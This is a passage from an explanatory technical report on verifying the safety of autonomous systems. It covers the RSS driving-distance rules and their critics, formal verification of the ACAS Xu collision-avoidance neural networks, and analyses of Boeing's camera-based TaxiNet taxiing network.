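Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the method to sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and they must respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. Cars side by side that are drifting together must stop drifting, while a car closing on the one ahead must brake. They prove that there will be no collisions if all road users follow the rules, an outcome they call "utopia". A single RSS car among ordinary drivers is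 guaranteed only that it will not be to blame for a collision.

To keep the calculation manageable, the car works out its response to each neighbour separately and follows the strictest one. The basic responses don't conflict because they only restrain the car. A rule that made it speed up when another car approached fast from behind could contradict the need to brake for the car ahead. But checking neighbours one at a time ignores how they may affect each other. In San Francisco, the Nissan threw a pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane, probably faster than any sensible speed limit assumed for pedestrians.

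A car can also obey the rules and still crash. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly, and motorway drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS permits this by letting the follower assume that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance. If that driver swerves round a stationary car at the last moment, the follower may hit it without being responsible under RSS. The swerving driver responded improperly but was not in the collision, so it is unclear who is to blame. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects to how RSS assigns blame in another case, when a driver helps somebody else by departing from the proper response.

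### Ice, hills and uncertain measurements

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that no single value of $b_{\min}$ will work on real roads. Their criticism is not fully independent, since Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast.

Tyre friction limits braking and depends on both the tyres and the road. On a downhill slope, the tyres press less firmly on the surface and gravity pulls against the brakes. If friction is the limit, a descent of one in ten reduces the example's braking rates from 4 and 8 m/s² to about 3 and 7, which raises the required gap from 56.5 to about 73 metres. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, leaving less for braking. Hot brakes, worn tyres or a splash from a puddle can weaken the rear car's braking further, while the front car may have better brakes than expected.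 The two cars may also be on different surfaces. In snow, the front car might brake on a cleared track while the rear car's tyres are slightly to one side, on ice.

Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a half-second response time. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 to 1.0 g and the front car at 0.7 to 1.0 g, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s², the safe gap is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip, the gap is 727 metres, so a car that always assumed these conditions would be useless on dry roads.

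Measurement error is a separate problem, because any run of sensor readings has a small chance of being badly wrong. More readings reduce that chance, but a car that may need to brake has little time to collect them. So a proof that relies on the measured gap being exact does not strictly apply to a real car.

They also found cases where the formula gives too short a distance. It compares only where the cars stop, so it can miss an earlier collision if the rear car has the better brakes. If the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8, the formula gives a safe distance of only 1.25 metres. But the gap shrinks by 3 metres in the second before the rear car responds, and by another 4.5 before the speeds match, so the cars need 7.5 metres. The original proof excluded this case by assuming that $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$,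 but software that used the formula without checking that condition could cause a crash. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected version.

The original proposal already allowed for different parameters on wet, icy or snowy roads. Koopman and colleagues build their remedy on that idea by dividing the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, into many small ones, such as flat dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph. Each has strict limits on its parameters, so engineers can prove a safe distance for it. The car switches between these domains as conditions change, preferably in advance, for example before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

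The remedy makes the proofs usable, but it leaves uncertainty about whether the car has selected the right domain. If the car selects "dry" on an icy road, the proof for dry roads does not apply. Koopman and colleagues accept this uncertainty and leave the mathematics of choosing the domain to future work. With their approach, engineers can at least measure how often the car is in conditions outside the limits of its selected domain.

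### What IEEE 2846 adopted

IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, published IEEE 2846 in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). Weast chaired the working group for more than two years before Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair. The standard adopts the idea of explicit assumptions about other road users but does not require developers to use RSS.

The IEEE standard lists the assumptions that a safety model must consider in each of a set of common situations. For example, when one vehicle follows another, the model must include an upper limit on the leader's braking, according to the IEEE working group's January 2022 overview. Other situations include pedestrians crossing and traffic hidden at a junction. The assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

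The overview uses symbols for these limits, and it is hard to agree on their values. A companion review of 30 technical documents found average pedestrian crossing speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, but also a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of a champion sprinter. The working group found few precedents in regulation, one of which was a German rule that lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

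The standard sets no pass mark for any situation. According to IEEE, it also excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A developer could therefore follow the standard and still build a car with the same perception faults as Uber's.

Two later documents fill some of the gaps. IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, gives guidance on choosing and validating the numbers. An amendment, 2846a, adds more situations and types of road user. IEEE (2026) was selling the approved draft by May 2026 and planned a formal reissue that summer.

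### Revisions and tests since 2025

Recent work has tried to set the parameters while the car is driving. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a neural network that relates images to text, to adapt the safe distance to the surroundings. It calculates the car's braking rate from the reported road friction and adds a margin that grows with speed and poor visibility. A friction coefficient of 0.2 gives a braking rate of about 2 m/s², which increases the gap in the earlier example from 56.5 to 117 metres. This deals with the problem of ice, provided the reported friction is right.

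*SafeCast* (2025), a traffic forecasting system, infers acceleration and braking limits from the recorded movements of road users. This should make its forecasts more realistic, but drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so recorded movements are a doubtful basis for setting $b_{\max}$ in a guarantee.

*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing, treats RSS distances as too conservative to show when a collision is physically unavoidable, so it replaces them with distances based on the physical limits of braking. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies the RSS formula to aircraft spacing in urban air corridors, and cautions that keeping each pair safely apart does not guarantee good traffic flow.

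None of these changes helps if the software fails to recognise what is ahead. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car cannot be sure of obeying even the first rule if its perception misses the vehicle in front. The Uber crash in Tempe involved the same problem. With the example's parameters, a car at 20 m/s needs 81.5 metres to stop for a pedestrian crossing its path, so RSS would have required the Uber car to start responding about 4 seconds before it hit the woman crossing the road. At that point, its software took her for a vehicle and did not expect her to cross.

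## ACAS Xu: verifying a neural network that avoids mid-air collisions

A neural network that receives distances, angles and speeds is easier to check than one that interprets camera images, because engineers can state exactly which outputs would be wrong for which inputs. One of the most popular test cases for verification tools is a set of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid other aircraft. The best tools can now prove or disprove each standard claim about these networks in under two minutes. Yet Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that a drone following the networks' advice perfectly could still come dangerously close to another aircraft.

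### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for manned and unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each manoeuvre can lead to several outcomes, each with a known probability. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter, to score every manoeuvre in every situation. The scores balance the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts.

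Seven inputs describe the situation.

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 0 to 60,760 feet, or 10 nautical miles |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | Any angle |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | Any angle |
| Speed of the drone | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
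| Time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | Nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | Five values |

Once a second, the system gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no action, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

The table of scores covers 120 million situations, with five scores for each (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers shrank the original table by a factor of 180. It would have to be smaller than about 120 megabytes to fit on older aircraft computers, and certifying new computers is slow and expensive.

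Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, penalising errors more heavily if they could change which advisory ranked best. The network needed only 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as looking up the table. To recover the speed, they trained a separate small network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of vertical separation time, making 45 networks. Each takes the other five inputs and produces five scores. The versions that other researchers later verified have six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters each.

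In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. They reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. Julian and colleagues warn that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every situation, and that neural networks would be unprecedented in certified safety-critical avionics. These networks were research prototypes. ACAS Xu flew on a NASA drone in 2014, before the networks were published.

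### Why a small network has so many cases

Each hidden neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Each neuron passes a positive sum through unchanged (it is "on") and turns a negative sum into zero (it is "off"). If you know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find its largest and smallest outputs. But $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ patterns of on and off, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network. Many of these patterns can never occur, but a verifier has to work out which. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

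A network with one input and two hidden neurons, adapted from the same paper, is small enough to verify by hand:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the specification is that $y$ must not exceed 1.5 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. To check this exactly, go through the patterns:

- If only $h_1$ is on, $x$ is positive and $y = x$, which is at most 1.
- If only $h_2$ is on, $x$ is negative and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1.
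- The neurons can't both be on, and they are both zero only at $x = 0$, where $y = 0$.

So $y$ always lies between 0 and 1, and the property holds.

Interval bounds avoid the separate cases by tracking only the range of each quantity. Since $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in $[0, 1]$, so their sum lies in $[0, 2]$. This takes a single pass through the network, however many patterns there are, but the result is inconclusive because the upper bound of 2 is more than 1.5. The bound is too high because the calculation does not account for both neurons depending on the same input. An output of 2 would require both neurons to equal 1, which needs $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ at the same time.

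One remedy is to split the range of $x$ at zero. On $[0, 1]$, $h_2$ is always zero, so the bounds on $y$ are $[0, 1]$, and the other half gives the same bounds. This method, called branch and bound, uses bounds that are quick to compute and splits the problem only where they are inconclusive.

Another remedy is to use bounds that still contain $x$. When $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both neurons gives

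$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} \;=\; 1$$

The $x$ terms cancel, which proves the property without splitting. Linear bounds alone work less well on larger networks, because each line leaves a gap above the true curve and the gaps build up from layer to layer. The best modern tools therefore combine linear bounds with splitting.

### Reluplex and its ten properties

Reluplex searches for an input that would violate a property by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and at first allows them to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after correcting it five times. If every case leads to a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property holds.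 Katz and colleagues found that after splitting about 10 per cent of the neurons, tighter bounds often determined whether each remaining neuron was on or off.

Researchers checked ten properties of the prototype networks, some on nearly all 45 and others on only one. In these networks, the advisory with the lowest score is the best.

| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
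| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 45 | Holds on 41; 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds on 1; fails on 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Holds | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear" | 42 | Holds | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 |
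| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Holds | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, previously "strong left": "clear" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 |

The whole set took about ten days of computing, not counting the runs that timed out. Reluplex was still a big advance over general-purpose solvers. On eight simpler questions, it needed at most 93 seconds each, while the best of the five general-purpose solvers tested finished only three within four hours.

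The two failures had different causes. Property 2 failed because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later proved acceptable, so the specification was wrong. Property 8 failed because of a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

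Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs, such as those sensor errors might cause, could change the advisory. At three of five test points in one network, they proved that no change up to the largest size tested would change it. At the other two, they found changes that did. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers monitored the rounding errors but could not rule out an effect on any of these proofs.

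### Faster tools and harder networks

Later verifiers rely much more on bounds. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, began with CROWN, a method that carries linear bounds through a network as in the hand calculation above. Its developers then made it tune the bounds' slopes automatically and include the on-or-off decisions from earlier splits in the bounds. They also added cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations. The calculations run on graphics processors, which can handle many at once.

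An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares such tools on equal-cost hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Each case had a limit of 116 seconds, so the full set would take at most about six hours. Some of the improvement over Reluplex comes from better hardware.

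In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases. The networks in the competition ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify.

| Task | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Cases | Most solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 62 |
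| Generating road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| Classifying small images (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 152 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |

Scores depend on how many inputs can vary and on how the cases were chosen. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed images that a basic method could verify. In another set of 60 image cases, the best tool solved only 38, but 18 of the 60 came from a pool that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds each. The scores are good for comparing tools, but they don't measure what share of practical problems a tool could solve.

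The answer to a "solved" case can also be wrong. If a tool claims that a property fails, anyone can check by running the network on the violating input. A claim that a property holds is much harder to confirm, and the organisers hope to eventually require a proof that other software can check. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

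### A correct advisory can still end in a collision

Property 3 requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. It covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so the gap closes at 1,940 feet per second or more. Within 0.7 seconds the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, which counts as a near mid-air collision if they are at the same altitude. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone only about 12 feet sideways. Satisfying the property therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because it can hold in a situation where no advisory could help.

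The property is open-loop, meaning it concerns a single output of the network. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, because each advisory affects the inputs for the next. VNN-COMP focuses on open-loop properties, as Sasaki (2026) notes in a report on a companion competition for closed-loop systems.

An open-loop tool can sometimes settle a closed-loop question. If engineers build the equations of motion into the network, the tool can check whether any single step leads out of the proposed safe set. If none does, the system stays safe indefinitely, by the same induction as in the proof for the warehouse robot. VNN-COMP included 12 cases of this kind, with two to six state variables each, and three tools solved them all. The difficulty is finding a suitable safe set.

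### Following the loop forwards

Reachability analysis calculates, step by step, all the states that a system could enter from given starting states, and checks whether any of them is dangerous. It does not need a safe set in advance. Because exact sets soon become too complicated, most tools use simpler sets that are slightly too large. If these sets avoid the danger, the real system does too. However, the excess from one step becomes part of the starting set for the next, so the error can build up.

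A drone that has drifted up to 1 mile to either side of its route illustrates the problem. Let $x$ be its distance to the right of the route in miles. Once a minute, a network with two hidden neurons calculates a correction $u$:

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, -x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x + u$$

The correction always equals $-x/2$, so the distance halves every minute. With interval bounds, however, each neuron's output lies in $[0, 1]$, so $u$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and adding this to $x$ gives a range of $[-1.5, 1.5]$. This range allows for a drone that is 1 mile to the right and steers further right, which the network would never make it do. The range widens in the same way at every step.

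| Minutes | True range of $x$ | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.4 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±58 |

If restricted airspace begins 3 miles from the route, the interval analysis raises a false alarm after three minutes. Linear bounds that keep $x$ in the formula give the exact range here. Splitting the starting range also helps, but the number of pieces can grow rapidly. In ACAS Xu the turning motion is more complicated, and the system switches between networks based on its last advisory. According to Bak and Tran, earlier forward analyses of the full ACAS Xu networks covered only particular scenarios with small sets of starting states.

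### Working backwards from a collision

The alternative is to work backward from the danger. In the example, a drone 3 miles off its route must have been 6 miles off a minute earlier, and 12 miles off a minute before that. None of these positions is within 1 mile of the route, where the drone started, so it can never reach the restricted airspace.

Bak and Tran applied this idea to ACAS Xu. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and a drone that follows every advisory immediately and exactly. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so they could do the analysis by running the networks, without reasoning about their neurons.

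The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small sets. On the first grid there were 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which a network would have given the advisory that leads to the near collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

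If no states remain for any of the sets, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches the start of an encounter, Bak and Tran replay that encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the near collision no longer occurs, they use a finer grid and repeat the search.

For the original networks, the search usually found a near collision within a minute of computing. In one, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision. At the moment of the switch, the intruder passed directly behind the drone, so the angle to it jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the input caused the failure.

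Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so the researchers tried again with the drone flying at 1,000 feet per second or more. They proved the rounded system safe at those speeds, and the proof took about 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 mph, faster than airliners usually cruise. When they allowed speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another near collision in the original networks.

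Random simulation was much less effective than the backward search. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, about 1 in 88,000 ended in a near collision, and the drone's speed in these cases never exceeded 452 feet per second. The backward search found a same-altitude case with the drone flying at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, another 150 million simulations produced only about seven near collisions.

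### What this means for real aircraft

The near collisions are strong evidence against these networks, because a collision avoidance system should at least be safe without the noisy sensors, slow responses and turning intruders that it would face in real use. The results do not show that ACAS Xu as a whole is unsafe, because the analysis covered an early prototype of the networks and not the lookup table. They also don't show whether compressing the table introduced the failures or whether the table has similar ones.

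These results also do not give an accident rate, because the random encounters covered all permitted speeds and directions evenly, whereas real traffic does not. An avoidance system can reduce total collisions while still causing some that would not have happened without it, as when the drone turned back into the intruder's path. The usual measure, which compares collisions with and without the system over many simulations, can hide such cases.

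The proof of safety at high speed is weaker evidence than the failures, because it holds only under the generous assumptions and only for the rounded system. It also checks for near collisions just once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can enter and leave the 500-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so the proof could miss an encounter between checks. Bak and Tran note that slightly larger sets would fix this.

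Engineers could remove the difference between the rounded system and the real one by building the rounding into the aircraft's software. The networks would then behave like a large lookup table. Bak and Tran think this could make certification easier, though it would usually make performance slightly worse. The proof would still depend on perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns.

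## TaxiNet: steering an aircraft from camera images

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway or runway. Its input is a camera image, whereas the ACAS Xu networks take five numbers, each with a stated range. Researchers have tried several ways of checking such an image-based network.

A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between its nose and the centreline. A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

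Boeing developed the system for Assured Autonomy, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Universities and other companies used it as a shared test problem for their assurance tools. It is a simple prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy, so its error rates are weak evidence of what a finished product could achieve.

### Why the earlier methods do not transfer

The main obstacle to verifying TaxiNet is writing the specification, not the network's size, since verification tools have handled far larger networks. Each ACAS Xu property begins with a region of inputs, such as intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. The equivalent for TaxiNet would be "all images of a runway", and nobody has a formula that separates those from other arrays of pixels. If a verifier allowed every pixel to take any value, almost all the images would be noise, and the network would fail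 on them for reasons unrelated to taxiing.

The correct output is just as hard to define. An image does not directly give the aircraft's position, and the same position produces different images at noon, in rain or beside a skid mark. Boeing's requirement is also a closed-loop property, because it concerns where the aircraft goes.

One partial answer is to prove, as researchers did for some ACAS Xu inputs, that slight changes to an image do not alter the output much. However, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that this misses changes in lighting and skid marks, which alter many pixels a lot. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.)

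### VerifAI: searching a simulator for failures

VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, describes scenes rather than pixels, and a flight simulator renders them. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used it for falsification in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. In each test, TaxiNet steered a simulated aircraft for 30 seconds.

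Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started up to 8 metres away from it, so Fremont and colleagues allowed ten seconds to get within that distance, and required the aircraft to stay there for the rest of the run:

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(|\text{cross-track error}| \le 1.5\ \text{m})$$

VerifAI also scores the margin by which a run passes or fails. Under the simpler rule that the aircraft must never stray more than 1.5 metres, a run in which it strays up to 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one in which it strays up to 4 metres scores −2.5. Search algorithms can use these scores to move towards conditions that produce worse runs.

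Random sampling alone found many failures. TaxiNet met the specification in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway altogether in 9.1 per cent. Plotting the scores against each condition revealed several causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off where another runway crossed and hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the markings were easy to see. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

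They then reran the failed runs with the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run passed, so the network had caused the failures, not the steering controller. They generated new sets of images for retraining, each the same size as the original set.

| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
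| New set, sampled at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, with extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version still drifted several metres at the crossing, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding more failure cases could also lower the pass rate. When Fremont and colleagues trained the 82 per cent version further with 20 per cent more images, all showing the crossing, its pass rate fell to 73 per cent.

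The method assumes that the simulator's images resemble real ones in the ways that matter, and that the chosen conditions include those that cause failures. The failures it finds are useful even if those assumptions are doubtful, because engineers can check for each one on a real runway. The pass rates are weaker evidence, because they depend on how often the tests sampled difficult conditions, such as starting at 30 degrees to the centreline, and because the retrained networks were tested on the same range of scenes they had learned from. Fremont and colleagues say a 14 per cent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

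### A generative model in place of the camera

Simulated runs can't cover every possible image, but a proof can if the images come from a mathematical function. Katz and colleagues trained a neural network to be that function, using a smaller relative of TaxiNet that takes only 128 grey pixels. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect 10,000 simulator images from known positions along 200 metres of one runway, and shrink each to 8 by 16 pixels.
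2. Train a generator to draw such images. A second network learns to tell its images from the originals, and the generator learns to fool it. The generator's inputs are the cross-track error, the heading error and two extra numbers that capture other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.
3. Connect the generator's output to the perception network's input. The combined network takes four numbers, so the tools for small networks work on it.
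4. Divide all the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculate the range of steering angles possible in each cell, and work out which cells the aircraft could enter next.

The steering angle is $\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$, where $p$ is the estimated cross-track error in metres and $\theta$ the estimated heading error in degrees. An aircraft 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead should steer 3.7 degrees back towards the centre. If the generator can produce images for which the network estimates anything from 4 to 6 metres, the steering angle can range from 3.0 to 4.4 degrees, and the analysis covers that whole range.

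Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s stays on the runway wherever it starts across the runway's width, provided its starting angle to the runway is reasonably small. If that angle is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably have no room to turn.

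The proof covers only images that the generator can draw. Unrealistic images among them only make the proof harder, but a missing realistic image could hide a failure. To look for gaps, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. Even the worst match was only slightly wrong about the angle of the runway's edge line. This suggests that the generator represents the 200 metres in the training set well, but the check didn't cover other weather, other times of day or a crossing runway. The proof therefore doesn't conflict with the failures that VerifAI found.

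As with ACAS Xu, the calculated sets are slightly too large, and the excess builds up. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces the excess by analysing two consecutive steps together. In one test with larger cells, this method proved the taxiing system safe at 3 seconds, which the original method could not do.

### A table of errors in place of the camera and the network

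Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, left out the images altogether. They needed to know only how often TaxiNet mistakes one position or heading for another, which they counted on 11,108 images from Boeing. They sorted the cross-track error into five classes and the heading into three. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
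|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They combined this table and a similar one for position with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. A program called PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway, by straying more than 8 metres from the centreline, or turn more than 35 degrees away from the centreline.

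A short case is easy to work out by hand. In this model, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead can leave the taxiway after three decisions at the earliest. To leave on the right, it must go through these steps:

| True state | Wrong action | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| On the centreline, pointing straight | Steers right | 26.6% |
| Right of centre, pointing right | Goes straight on | 19.9% |
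| Far right, pointing right | Goes straight on | 17.2% |

The first probability comes mainly from images in which TaxiNet gets the position right (84.2 per cent) but mistakes a straight heading for a left one (30.4 per cent). The model treats these as independent, so both happen in 25.6 per cent of cases, and two rarer combinations make up the rest. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.9 per cent. The aircraft is much less likely to leave on the left (about 0.006 per cent) because TaxiNet rarely misjudges a left heading. TaxiNet misjudges a straight heading about a third of the time, but the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three decisions in only about one run in 110, because the controller corrects most mistakes at the next image.

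Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime guard, which rejects an image if the network's neurons show a pattern linked to bad estimates in earlier tests. The system then takes another image, and stops trying after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 18 per cent of the images and raised the accuracy on heading from 70 to 76 per cent. With the guard's error tables, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three decisions falls from 0.9 to about 0.4 per cent.

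Error rates estimated from a finite set of images are uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but within two hours of computing time they could do so only for runs of four steps. The whole method also assumes that conditions in operation match those in the data set, and that each image is an independent sample.

### Errors that persist

Consecutive images are correlated because they show nearly the same scene in the same light. Suppose a network is wrong in one image out of ten, and three wrong estimates in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, any three consecutive images have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing this. If all the errors come from a shadow that is present throughout one run in ten, the chance is 1 in 10, even though the error rate per image is the same. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding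 for Open-World Robots* (2026) raises the same problem with missed hazards, because a hazard that is hard to detect now will probably be hard to detect a moment later.

Persistent errors also weaken the guard. If it rejects an image because of low sun, it will probably reject the next nine as well. Ten rejections in a row would happen about once in 30 million attempts only if rejections were independent.

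In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images into bright and dark groups and built an error table for each. TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability that an aircraft would stray too far in 40 steps if it was at least 90 per cent likely to start on the centreline and pointing straight.

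| Light during the run | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright or dark at random at each step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the prediction from a single combined table, which is ten times too high for a bright run and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. The prediction is less misleading as an average over many runs. The accuracy figures imply that about 43 per cent of the images are bright, and if 43 per cent of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark, about 33 per cent would fail. TaxiNet makes so many errors in the dark that it often fails even when they don't persist. For a network that rarely makes errors, the average could also be badly wrong, as in the shadow example.

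Within each lighting condition, Watson and colleagues still assume independent errors, so a shadow on a bright day would invalidate the calculation again. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) avoids this by counting whole runs instead of images. It adjusts an obstacle detector using a sample of environments, recording for each one whether the detector ever misses an obstacle. The limit then applies to the chance of any miss during a whole run in a new environment, even if misses cluster together. The method requires data from many environments, and the new one must be of the same general kind.

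### Tests on real aircraft

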